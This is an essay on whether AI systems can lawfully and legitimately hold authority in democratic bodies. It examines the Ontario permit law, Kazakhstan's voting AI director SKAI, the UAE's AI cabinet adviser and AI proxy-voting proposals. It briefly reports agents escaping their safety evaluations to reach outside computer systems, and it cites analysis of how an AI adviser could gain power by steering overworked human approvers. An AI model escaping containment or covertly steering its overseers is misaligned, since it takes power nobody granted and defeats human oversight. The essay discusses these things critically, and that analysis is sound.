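# Can AI systems hold authority in democratic institutions? Trust, capability and lawful authority

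## How authority differs from capability and trust

Whether an AI system can hold authority in a democratic institution is a question of political philosophy and public law. Some people propose giving AI systems seats, votes or titles in city councils, parliaments and ministries, and Albania's government has already named one a minister. Opponents argue that authority over people must stay with people, because they can lose it. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing between what a system can do, whether anyone trusts it, and whether the law empowers it to decide.

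A chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to act on the answer, whereas an AI agent is given a goal and access to tools, and chooses and carries out the steps itself. These steps may include running code, editing a database or calling on another agent.

### Power, lawful authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes or make others comply, with or without a right to do so. A burglar has power over a household while he is in it. AI agents have also had power without a right to it. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, recounts disclosures from July 2026 about agents that crossed the boundaries of their safety evaluations and reached the computer systems of outside organisations. Nobody had knowingly authorised this, and it apparently happened because people had set up the containment badly.

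Lawful authority is narrower than capability or trust. It exists only where a legal rule gives a particular holder the power to make binding decisions, within limits. A judge, for example, can send a defendant to prison only when she is sitting in court and the court has jurisdiction over the case.

Legitimacy is the moral right to rule, and a lawful authority may lack it. Harvard Magazine's *Leadership without good judgment undermines government legitimacy* describes an imaginary monarch whom the Harvard political theorist Arthur Applbaum uses to test this idea. She governs with absolute wisdom and leaves her subjects free in everything except politics. Her decrees might be fully valid as law, but Applbaum still counts her as illegitimate because her subjects have no say in who rules them.

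Political philosophers and sociologists use some of the same terms differently, which causes confusion. Political philosophers distinguish de facto authority from normative authority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). A state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them think it has the right to command. It has normative authority only if it actually has that right. Sociologists who follow Max Weber often use "legitimate" for what philosophers call de facto. For Weber, legitimacy consists in what people believe about a regime, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. Public belief that a machine had the right to rule would therefore largely make it legitimate in Weber's sense, even if the public were wrong about that right.

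Philosophers distinguish theoretical from practical authority. A doctor has theoretical authority because a diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a legislature has practical authority because a speed limit gives drivers a reason to do something. Most theorists add that a legitimate authority's directives create a duty because the right body issued them in the right form, whatever they require, as long as they fall within that body's power. An AI system could be the best theoretical authority on fire exits in the country and have no practical authority over any building. Philosophers separately dispute whether great competence could ever ground a moral right to decide.

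### Office, mandate and delegation

Lawful authority in government usually comes with a public office. The law sets the office's powers and duties, and the office remains when the person holding it leaves. In Ontario, Canada, for example, every municipal council must appoint a chief building official, who decides on building permits. When that person retires, the next chief building official has the same powers.

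A mandate is a grant of power with a known giver, a stated scope and an end. For machines, Nguyen, who runs a policy organisation, the Boston Global Forum, also wants an identifiable human authority to grant the mandate knowingly, watch its use continuously and be able to revoke it at once. Nguyen treats giving the system a new tool or access to new data as a change of power that needs fresh authorisation. Some computer scientists now use "mandate" in much the same way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent "delegated" when a mandate is in force, meaning that a principal (the person or body for whom the agent acts) has handed over a limited capacity to act but kept the authority that the mandate records.

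Delegation means letting another exercise a power while remaining responsible for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) instead defines delegation so that responsibility and accountability transfer along with the task. That definition may suit a firm that hires a contractor, since the firm can sue the contractor, but it fits badly when the task goes to a program. Nobody can fine a program or punish it by voting it out of office, so responsibility transferred to it is more or less lost.

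Governments have long delegated to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in American administrative law, the rules that govern government agencies. Congress may give an agency power only if it also supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of major importance it must be extremely explicit. Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical conclusion is correct, but they can check whether the agency considered the whole record of evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI systems, perhaps with an accountable human keeping the final say. The parallel is useful but, as Caputo concedes, imperfect. Unlike an agency, an AI system has no officials inside it whom a court can order to act and a legislature can question, and this difference matters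 a lot for public office.

The power to delegate must also have a legal source. The Government of Ontario's *Building Code Act, 1992*, as its text stood in 2019, allows the provincial director in charge of building regulation to delegate powers in writing and attach conditions, but only to public servants who work in one named ministry. The director could ask a highly capable person outside the ministry for advice but could not delegate powers to them.

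### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, in the sense that matters to a public body, is willingness to depend on another party without checking each act. Earned trust rests on a record of past conduct. Philosophers have tried to say what else trust involves, and the answer affects whether anyone can trust a machine at all.

In her influential 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. After someone poisons food on a shop's shelves, customers who no longer trust other shoppers may still rely on those shoppers' fear of the security guards to prevent another poisoning. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

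Baier also held that trust has a scope, because one person trusts another with a particular thing. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple, thinking it would look better, has acted in an untrustworthy way even if they meant well. An AI system could fail in the same way by improving something nobody had asked it to change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the main objections to her account: people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Most philosophers still agree that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires.

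The British philosopher Onora O'Neill moved the emphasis from trust, an attitude in the person who depends on someone, to trustworthiness, a property of the person depended on. In the Holberg Prize's interview *What ought we do?*, she calls trustworthiness the more important of the two and trust the response to it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the familiar aim of having more trust misconceived. This makes sense, since swindlers attract trust and honest people sometimes cannot get any. A city that successfully campaigned to raise trust in bad permit software, without improving it, would make its residents less safe.

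Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI is not the kind of thing people can trust. He sorts theories of trust into three families. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do as hoped, whatever their motive. The affective account adds good will, and the normative account adds a commitment to do what one ought to do. AI systems can meet the conditions that all three accounts share, since people can feel confident in a system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its failures. But a system has no feelings towards the people who depend on it, and nobody can hold it responsible, so it fails the affective and normative accounts. Ryan thinks the rational account describes reliance rather than trust. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. He limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems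 built for specific tasks, so it does not cover today's general-purpose agents. However, a wider range of skills does not obviously give a system good will or make it something people can hold responsible.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person, someone who can deserve gratitude or reproach, while relying on an alarm clock is not. They take no position on whether an AI system could be a person, but they argue that developers who call a system safe because it is only a tool should speak of its reliability, not its honesty. They also report the rival view of Simion and Kelp that artefacts have functions, functions bring norms, and a machine disposed to meet its norms is trustworthy in the full sense. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*,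 Viehoff (2023) describes a field that remains split over whether to extend the concept of trust to AI systems.

Part of the disagreement arises because "trust" can mean two things. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) draws on research by Malle and Ullman into how ordinary people use trust-related terms. The terms fall into two groups, performance trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (sincere, ethical), and a high score on the first may not be evidence of the second. A permit office needs performance trust for most of its daily work. The philosophers' doubts start to matter when something goes wrong, such as when a balcony collapses and the family wants to know who let it happen.

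### How the three come apart

People in human institutions have capability, trust and lawful authority in different combinations. A retired judge may have great legal skill and the confidence of every lawyer in the county. If she writes a judgment in her neighbours' boundary dispute, they may choose to follow it, but no bailiff will enforce it, because her jurisdiction ended when she left office. A building inspector who misreads the code and whom no builder respects can still order work to stop, and the order binds until someone with the power to lift it does so. An able newcomer with top exam marks has capability but neither trust nor authority, because nobody has seen her work or appointed her.

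| Capable | Trusted | Lawful authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A respected chief building official in post |
| Yes | Yes | No | A retired judge |
| Yes | No | Yes | An able official in her first week, unknown to everyone |
| Yes | No | No | An able newcomer with top marks and no post |
| No | Yes | Yes | A well-liked mayor who cannot read a budget |
| No | Yes | No | A charming quack with loyal patients |
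| No | No | Yes | A poor official whose orders still bind |
| No | No | No | A passer-by shouting instructions at a building site |

Legitimacy would need a column of its own, since the poor official may serve a government with or without a moral right to rule.

In practice people often infer one of these from another, most often authority from trust. Liebig's *Trust Doesn't Automatically Transfer Authority* describes an engineer who asks an AI agent to find out why a pump is vibrating. The agent sends the readings to a second agent that specialises in vibration. The engineer knows what the specialist is, has evidence of its skill and is happy to rely on its analysis. But that skill does not give the specialist permission to open the engineer's work orders, look at neighbouring equipment or file a maintenance request. Somebody has to decide what it may do, and Liebig would prefer that another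 agent not make that decision.

### An AI system and the building permit

Suppose a city council asks an AI system to decide building permits. Existing practice is fairly close to this. The City of Toronto's *Building Permit Application Pre-Check* describes a tool that compares a homeowner's drawings with zoning rules and parts of the building code, then labels each item "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant". The tool does not approve applications, and city staff review every application in full whether or not the applicant used it. The City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes* announces a similar screening tool with the same restriction. Neither city has given its software authority or trusts it much, in the sense of depending on it without checking.

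Establishing capability requires a test under stated conditions. Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that Seattle's pilot of CivCheck, the product that Toronto uses, found the software 87% accurate in checking whether applications were complete and 92% accurate in checking designs for compliance. Roughly one completeness check in eight was therefore wrong. These overall figures also don't distinguish between kinds of error. A council would care about the difference, because wrongly approving a staircase may kill someone, while wrongly flagging a deck delays the applicant by a week.

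Those two tasks are also only part of the decision. Ontario's building officials have to judge "alternative solutions", designs that depart from the code's technical requirements but may perform as well. Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, who directs Honolulu's permitting department, told Stateline that AI does not necessarily catch the greyer areas of a project, such as unusual site conditions or effects on the neighbourhood. A good score on completeness checks is not evidence that a system can judge these matters.

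Earned trust requires a record from real use, and Honolulu has begun to build one with CivCheck, software that checks permit applications. For one- and two-family houses, the average number of review cycles per application fell from 3.4 to 1.4. Applications that went through CivCheck needed an average of 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5 for the rest, and the average time an applicant spent in the process fell from 73 days to 32.5. City officials and the vendor supplied these figures. The software's share of the improvement is uncertain because the city was also overhauling its permitting process and introducing a new online platform, and careful applicants may be more likely to use a checking tool.

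Honolulu's record has a more basic limit because it concerns a tool that helps applicants tidy their paperwork. A council that wanted to trust a system with permit decisions would need to know how many of its decisions a court or reviewer later overturned, how many buildings it approved turned out to be unsafe, and how it handled applicants who tried to fool it. A city could gather some of this evidence without giving the system any power. It could have the system write a verdict on every application, keep the verdicts sealed until officials had decided, and then compare the two.

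Lawful authority differs in kind from capability and trust because it requires a legal grant, which no amount of testing or experience can replace. The Government of Ontario's *Building regulation*, a guide to municipal responsibilities, explains that provincial law assigns building permit decisions to the chief building official, who acts independently of the municipal council. The council appoints the official but has no role in deciding applications. It therefore could not give an AI system the power to decide permits, and the province would have to change the law to do so.

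Candidates for the official's position must pass legal and technical examinations on the building code, which test their capability. The council must then appoint one of them, and the municipal clerk signs a certificate of appointment. Passing the exams makes nobody an official, so an AI system with a perfect score would have no more authority than a capable person who had not been appointed. The appointment also brings duties and powers. Under the Act's 2019 text, the official must issue a permit unless one of several listed grounds applies, such as an unlawful design, an incomplete application or unpaid fees. The official must give the applicant all the reasons for a refusal, and may revoke a permit issued in error. Lawyers and political theorists would call this answerability, meaning that an identifiable person has to explain the decision and bear the consequences.

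A new statute could in principle give an official's legal authority to an AI system, but whether the system held that authority legitimately would still be an open question. Applbaum's monarch had all the legal authority she needed, and that did not settle whether her rule was legitimate.

### The ladder of roles

Between a spell-checker and a ruler there are many positions, and proposals for AI in government often blur them. Five are enough for most purposes:

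1. A tool performs a task that a person sets and returns the result. It measures the distance from a planned wall to the property line.
2. An adviser recommends a decision. It reports that the official should refuse the permit because the second exit is too narrow.
3. An observer sits with the body that decides and may speak there, but has no vote.
4. A voting member casts a vote that counts towards the result.
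5. A sole decision-maker decides alone, and the decision stands unless someone with the power to do so overturns it.

An AI system first holds lawful authority when it has a vote. If its role is more limited, the people in charge can ignore everything it produces and still make a valid decision. When it has a vote or a greater role, a legal rule makes its output count towards the decision. A single voting member holds only a share of the body's authority, but that share decides the case when the other members split evenly.

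An observer may have a legal right to attend, but that right does not give it the power to bind anyone, and it does not gain that power when nobody objects to its proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consent retells an example from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer, in which a window washer swings into a boardroom and puts a proposal to the directors. Nobody objects, but the board has not agreed to anything, because the window washer had no standing to make the proposal. Similarly, if an AI observer suggests a ruling and the committee moves on to the next item, the committee has not adopted that ruling.

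Job titles are a poor guide to how much authority someone holds. A more reliable test is whether the person who receives their output may lawfully disregard it. Ontario lets municipalities contract private firms, known as registered code agencies, to do some of a building department's work, including reviewing plans. Under the 2019 text of the Government of Ontario's Act, an official who receives an application with a proper plans review certificate may not refuse the permit on the ground that the building breaches the code. The official can still refuse for other reasons, such as unpaid fees, but the firm decides the question of code compliance, even though it looks like an adviser. If the province gave an AI system's compliance report the same effect as that certificate, the system would hold lawful authority over part of every permit, even without being called a member or an official.

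An AI system that only advises can have power over decisions it has no authority to make. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes what a system is permitted to do from what it can cause, and lists influence over the person who holds the decision rights as one route to power. For example, Ontario's building code allows ten days to approve or refuse a permit for a house. An official with many applications who signs whatever the adviser recommends keeps all of the lawful authority but exercises hardly any of it. The paper says human approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has adequate information, competence and time, and can refuse in practice.

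## Proposals to give AI systems a seat

When an overworked official signs whatever the software recommends, the software gains power that nobody decided to give it. One response is to give it a formal, publicly acknowledged seat on the body that decides, under rules. Supporters add that an AI member would have more knowledge than its colleagues, take no bribes, work at any hour and retain a record of what the body decided ten years ago.

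Few AI systems have a seat on a collective body. The clearest examples are an adviser to the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, a voting director at a Kazakh state fund and a boardroom observer at a company in Abu Dhabi, all outside democratic government. Albania's virtual minister has a title and a portfolio but no seat on a collective body. The democratic example, from New Zealand, is still a petition.

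### Seats for advisers

New Zealand's government has an AI Advisory Panel of six experts and an observer. Adam Holt, who calls himself an AI innovator, wants an AI system to join them. His petition site, *Add an AI member to New Zealand's AI Advisory Panel*, asks the House of Representatives to urge the government to create "an AI member position" that would offer "unique computational perspectives". It doesn't specify which system would join, who would choose it, how long it would serve or who could remove it.

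The proposal is modest because the panel only advises, and ministers could disregard any of its members, including the AI. Parliament would only urge the government to create the position, and the government could decline. The site lists the petition as open for signature and shows no answer from Parliament.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further, though its cabinet answers to the country's rulers rather than to voters. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). His statement also gave the system a place on a ministerial council and on the boards of all federal bodies and government companies (Gulf Today, *Sheikh Mohammed announces new ministry in UAE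 government*, 2025). According to Gulf Business, he had consulted the president and had his approval. The two men could presumably also end the arrangement.

The plan appears to have taken effect. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates the deployment to January 2026. Officials have been careful to call the system an adviser. That same month the cabinet's secretary-general told an audience in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The system's actual power depends on whether it drafts the briefing papers for every board, which would give it a great deal, or answers an occasional question, which would give it almost none.

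### A vote and an observer's chair

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, controls the country's national companies. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. In September 2025 the board gained a member called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

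The government elects the fund's directors for terms of up to three years and can remove them early, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. In March 2026 it removed a human director, Yerbolat Dossayev, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026). Dossayev had just lost his post in the president's administration. The government could presumably dismiss SKAI just as quickly. After the government elected Dossayev's replacement, the exchange's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) reported eight directors. That figure matches the fund's own list only if SKAI is one of the eight, so the appointment was more than a launch announcement.

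Samruk-Kazyna's board decides by simple majority, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, and from late September to 20 December 2025 it consisted of six people and SKAI. If the six had split evenly, SKAI's vote would have decided the matter. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko therefore somewhat understated the vote's importance when he told Fergana News that SKAI has only one vote and that people will make the decisions. The fund's attendance figures do not record how each director voted, so they cannot show whether such a split ever happened.

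Fergana News reports that a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on its investments in 2014, so SKAI may not be the first machine with a boardroom vote. Where company law requires directors to be natural persons, a firm can't lawfully appoint an algorithm to its board.

International Holding Company (IHC), in Abu Dhabi, was more cautious. In 2024 it appointed a system called Aiden Insight to its board as an observer without a vote, according to Fergana News. A version that IHC unveiled in 2025 offers a live news feed with analysis, quick access to financial indicators and tools for analysing the company's whole portfolio, all of which directors could get from a good internal website.

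| Body | Role | Who chooses the system | Who could remove it | In effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's AI Advisory Panel | Adviser | Petition does not specify | Petition does not specify | No |
| UAE cabinet, a ministerial council and federal boards | Adviser | Prime minister, with the president's approval | Presumably the same two | Yes, from January 2026 |
| Samruk-Kazyna's board | Voting member | The government, as sole shareholder | The government | Yes, from September 2025 |
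| IHC's board | Observer | The company | Presumably the company | Yes, from 2024 |

### Admission by test

In the three cases that took effect, the people in charge of the body also chose its AI member. A certified AI participant would first have to pass a set test. The UAE came closest to this, as its wider rollout followed successful trials with the cabinet, according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*. But a trial is not an independent test if the same government runs it, judges the result and then makes the appointment.

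The Boston Global Forum has published a series of papers on who may hold power in an age of AI, including *Who May Lead?* and *Who May Verify?*. Nguyen summarizes these two papers as holding that capability confers no legitimacy and that legitimacy cannot be self-certified. If so, a system could not earn a seat by passing a test, however hard, and its developer could not vouch for its right to one. The Forum still wants to measure trustworthiness, and its AIWS trust standards are part of a scheme that it says will let people define, audit and rate trust (Boston Global Forum, 2026).

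According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS*, the Forum also wants any AI system with continuing responsibilities to have a mandate, and every consequential action to be traceable to a human who can answer for it. SKAI comes fairly close to having a mandate, since the government elected it to a board with a defined remit and limited terms. Making someone answerable for its actions is harder. Samruk-Kazyna tells its directors that they stay responsible for the board's decisions even when a committee has studied the matter. That rule gives human directors a reason to read the papers but gives SKAI none, so the fund would need to name a person to answer for SKAI's vote.

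### Competence and memory

Competence is the most obvious reason to give an AI system a seat, and a good one. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 issues in 2025, and its independent directors have other work. One runs Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable-energy company, and another sits on the boards of at least ten other organisations. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) says SKAI can process financial, operational and market data in real time, forecast risks and make a recommendation on every agenda item, which a part-time director could not do.

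An AI system could also plausibly contribute at this level. The Michael Dukakis Institute, citing Anthropic's disclosure, reports that the company's model Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February.

There is less public evidence from the seats themselves. At its first board meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers over nine months had risen by 75 per cent from the same period a year earlier, to 721 billion tenge. It also forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its purchasing plan for the year. This was useful, but a finance department could have supplied it. The government's account also lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier period. A fund would not normally have fewer contracts than suppliers, so one of the numbers is probably wrong, and the account doesn't show whether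 any mistake came from SKAI or a press officer.

Holt offers his own petition site as a demonstration. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, researched New Zealand's AI policy, drafted the petition and built the site in three hours while he did other work. The speed is impressive. The site's sample advice on privacy is sensible but ordinary: privacy by design, templates for impact assessments and guidelines on collecting less data. The panel already includes a privacy specialist who developed an assessment toolkit for government algorithms and could presumably have written the same list. Any panel member could also ask an AI system the same question before a meeting, without any action by Parliament.

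SKAI has a useful advantage over the human directors in institutional memory. The fund trained it on board documents going back to 2008, whereas the longest-serving human director joined in 2020. Dossayev served for about three months and attended none of the three meetings held during his time on the board in 2025. A new director could ask SKAI whether the fund had tried a similar deal before and how it had turned out.

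But the record includes the board's bad decisions as well as its good ones. Fergana News describes years of criticism of the fund for opaque procurement and unqualified appointments, which led President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev to order a review in January 2022. A system that learned from those years might treat some of the practices he wanted to change as normal. Minutes also tend to record what a board decided more fully than why, and a retired director may remember arguments that nobody wrote down. An archive is just as useful to the board if the system searching it has no vote.

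### Bribes and loyalties

An AI system has no personal finances or relatives to favour, which is probably its main attraction in a country with a corruption problem. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan says that SKAI's accuracy and independence "significantly reduce the influence of human factors". Albania's government assigned its virtual minister to oversee public tenders for similar reasons.

But the people who control the system can take bribes. Polovinko points out that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn how they are worded. Someone could also choose which documents the system sees, or replace the model with a different version. A corrupt contractor might then need to win over only a technician or a member of the fund's staff, whom fewer people would be watching, rather than a prime minister or a foreign director who has a reputation to lose.

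SKAI's independence is doubtful even if everyone involved is honest. Samruk-Kazyna announced SKAI as an independent member of its board but does not count it among the board's four independent directors. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The fund's rules require directors to abstain from voting on matters in which they have a conflict of interest. Colleagues would expect a human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom for an office and a salary to abstain from votes about the company.

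Holt makes a related claim for New Zealand, that an AI member would be neutral because it has no institutional affiliation and no career to protect. But the company that made it could have an interest in the advice it gives. If the panel used the model that built Holt's site, an Anthropic product would be advising the government on how to regulate Anthropic. A human adviser from the company would at least declare that interest. The same question arises in the UAE. The ministerial council that was to include the AI system now also supervises the spread of AI through the federal government, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*, so the system's supplier may have an interest in how much more AI the government buys.

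Another weakness of the UAE's plan is that it puts one system on many bodies. A bribed director corrupts one board, and the other boards may notice. If someone tampered with the National Artificial Intelligence System, or if it was consistently biased towards one kind of project, the same bad advice could reach the cabinet and every federal board at once. The boards might then take their agreement as confirmation that the advice was sound.

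### Constant availability

CitiesToBe's *Could AI Replace a Mayor?* (2026) opens with an imagined local leader who never takes a break and can draw on information from the past and present. Holt also promises an adviser available around the clock. Constant availability could matter a lot in a flood or a power failure, because the right official may be asleep when the first decision has to be made.

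Constant availability matters less on a board. Samruk-Kazyna's directors held 21 meetings in 2025 and voted without gathering in person in 16 of them. Five human directors took part in all 21, while SKAI took part in six of the seven held after it joined. The fund attributes absences only to "objective reasons". Availability is more useful between meetings, when an AI system acting as an adviser can explain a clause to a director who is reading a long contract at midnight.

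The CitiesToBe article concludes that AI could technically replace a mayor but that cities should not let it. It argues that voters want someone who can take criticism for bad management and lead when data is lacking.

### What a vote would add

Most of these benefits come from the system's analysis, which the body can use without giving the system a vote. Supporters of a vote reasonably reply that people ignore advice, especially when it is inconvenient. A board that wants to award a contract to a minister's friend can ignore an AI adviser's objections, but it would have to count the system's vote.

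This reply works only when the vote is close. Against a corrupt majority, SKAI would lose by seven votes to one, and the contract would go ahead. Publishing SKAI's objection would probably do more good, because auditors, journalists and prosecutors could then read it. A government could also require the board to give written reasons whenever it rejects the system's advice. That would make the advice harder to ignore while leaving the decision with people.

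Boards sometimes split because members read the figures differently, and then a better analyst could help. But they also split because some members want jobs in a poor region and others want a higher return, and more data will not settle how much a job there is worth. An AI system with the casting vote would make that choice for everyone, using priorities that its developers or prompt-writers had, perhaps without noticing, given it.

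### Power exercised in the open

The most ambitious argument for giving AI systems a seat starts from the claim that they already exercise power. They screen job applicants, flag benefit claims and decide what people read. Supporters say that if AI systems will have this power anyway, they should exercise it openly, in a defined role and under rules.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) gives the fullest theory of this claim. It divides society into four actors: People, the State, Enterprises and, most recently, certain AI systems. Each can hold five kinds of power. Economic power allocates resources, epistemic power controls what counts as fact, and narrative power shapes how people interpret the facts. Authoritative power depends on people accepting a right to command, and physical power depends on force. The paper finds that AI is currently strongest in epistemic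 and narrative power.

On this account, an AI system counts as an actor when others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A bank's fraud-detection system qualifies when it flags a customer and the bank freezes the account. Markets are excluded because they have no identifiable centre that produces decisions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues stress that the claim is functional. It concerns what AI systems do in society and leaves aside whether they are conscious or have moral status. They compare AI systems with corporations, which the law came to treat as actors for practical reasons, without assuming that they have souls.

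Holt's petition sometimes goes further and suggests that AI is owed a seat. His site says that AI "deserves a voice in its own governance" and places an AI seat in a line of New Zealand firsts that began with votes for women in 1893. Women had a claim to the vote because laws bound them and affected their lives. An AI system would need interests of its own to have a similar claim, and *The Digital Gorilla* deliberately does not argue that it has any.

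Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also attribute a weak kind of legitimacy to AI systems. They call it "entirely derivative" because it comes from the people and institutions that use the systems. They are writing about whether people accept a system's outputs, which is closer to trust than to a moral right to rule. One of their examples is the algorithm that assigned British school grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. They take the episode as evidence that this kind of acceptance can collapse quickly. The episode also counts somewhat against treating the algorithm as an actor, since ministers both chose and withdrew it.

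The paper proposes a "federalized, polycentric" system of governance, with several centres of authority and with checks and balances among the four actors. AI systems would check the other three and be checked by them. The paper calls for oversight bodies, audits and ways for people to contest a system's decisions. It addresses liberal democracies with market economies and leaves other political systems for separate study. A country could adopt all these measures without giving an AI system a seat. An AI system could also act as a check without having a vote, for example by reporting irregular spending to a human auditor.

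The argument that AI systems already hold power also fits the proposed seats poorly. A chatbot on New Zealand's panel would not count as an actor under the paper's own test, because ministers could override it by doing nothing. The systems that do count are in banks, hiring departments and welfare offices. The paper's British examples include a fraud-detection system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims and left claimants with no real way to contest the decision. Those claimants needed to know that an algorithm had flagged them and needed an official with the power to correct the mistake, and giving a different system a seat on an advisory panel would have provided neither.

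## Proposals to let AI systems vote for citizens or for themselves

A citizen could have an AI system vote on their behalf, as an AI proxy. An AI system might also one day have interests of its own, and then it might deserve representation for the same reasons that people do. Neither argument for giving it a vote assumes that it knows more than people do.

### A bot for every citizen

The case for AI proxies starts with people's lack of time for politics. In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo gives the example of Madrid, where residents could decide how to spend tens of millions of euros of public money, but only a few proposals attracted more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that lets the public vote on Senate bills has run for more than a decade but gets only a few thousand votes.

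Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, so that the public could vote on every law. Lavi calls the agents together a "democratic swarm". The design has four steps:

1. Developers train each agent to reflect its owner's political opinions, ethical intuitions and preferences about the use of resources.
2. The owner decides how much freedom the agent has, and can change this at any time.
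3. When somebody proposes a law, every agent processes the text and casts a vote that follows its owner's preferences.
4. The owner can step in and decide any particular matter personally.

Lavi offers this as a simplified vision and specifies no method for the first step, which is the hardest. Most people have no opinion on harbour fees until somebody explains them, so an agent voting on them would have to construct an opinion from what it knew about its owner. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer, who represents the client's interests and knows more about the subject. But a client's interests and opinions can conflict. An owner who wants lower fuel taxes may live on a flood plain, and the agent would have to choose whether to follow the owner's opinion or interests.

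Lavi also answers some objections. A constitution would set separate procedures for more fundamental laws, so that a swarm could not easily vote away basic rights in a moment of anger. On privacy, Lavi replies that armies and banks largely manage to protect their digital systems, and that people now care less about keeping their politics private. The point about people caring less overlooks much of the purpose of a secret ballot, which is to stop an employer or a vote-buyer from checking how someone voted. An agent that kept a record of its votes could let them check. Lavi worries most that politicians would have to build a system that took away their own power. Lavi's only answer is a version of Pascal's wager, in which the idea has a small chance if someone develops it and none if nobody does.

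### How a proxy would learn, and when it would ask

Hidalgo, who first had the idea in 2018, proposes giving each citizen a "digital twin" that predicts how they would vote on a bill before parliament. The citizen volunteers survey answers, corrections to the twin's mistakes and, if they like, records of what they read, buy and post. They choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and can switch to another at any time. Their data stays in a store that they control, and the algorithms run there. Hidalgo compares this arrangement to email, which many universities and companies provide and no single firm controls.

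He is more cautious than Lavi. He wants unofficial experiments in which the twins' votes have no legal force, and he thinks the number of decisions people pass to their twins can be adjusted. If every twin copied the vote of its user's elected representative, the result would be the same as today's. In 2019, the year after his TED talk, he wrote that software such as Alexa fell far short of what a twin would need. Language models have since closed much of that gap, because they can read a bill and interview a voter about it.

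AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes an AI proxy that votes for its owner when the owner's past votes and conversations make their position clear, and asks the owner when they don't. It can also guess the owner's answer and then check, so that the owner learns how far to rely on it. With proxies like this, people could vote on hundreds of ballot items, and a popular measure that failed because its wording was slightly wrong could be revised and voted on again without waiting years for the next ballot. The weak point is the proxy's estimate of its own certainty, because a proxy with a mistaken picture of its owner may be confident and never ask.

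### What Habermolt's builders found

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through open discussions, joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Agents also propose statements that the whole group might accept, and each agent ranks all the statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, then picks a winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of the agent's actions that another AI model rates as likely to misrepresent them.

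When the researchers wrote up their results, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 discussions. The opinions that agents wrote on their own were noticeably alike. Their average similarity score within a discussion was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Agents with longer notes wrote, if anything, slightly more typical opinions.

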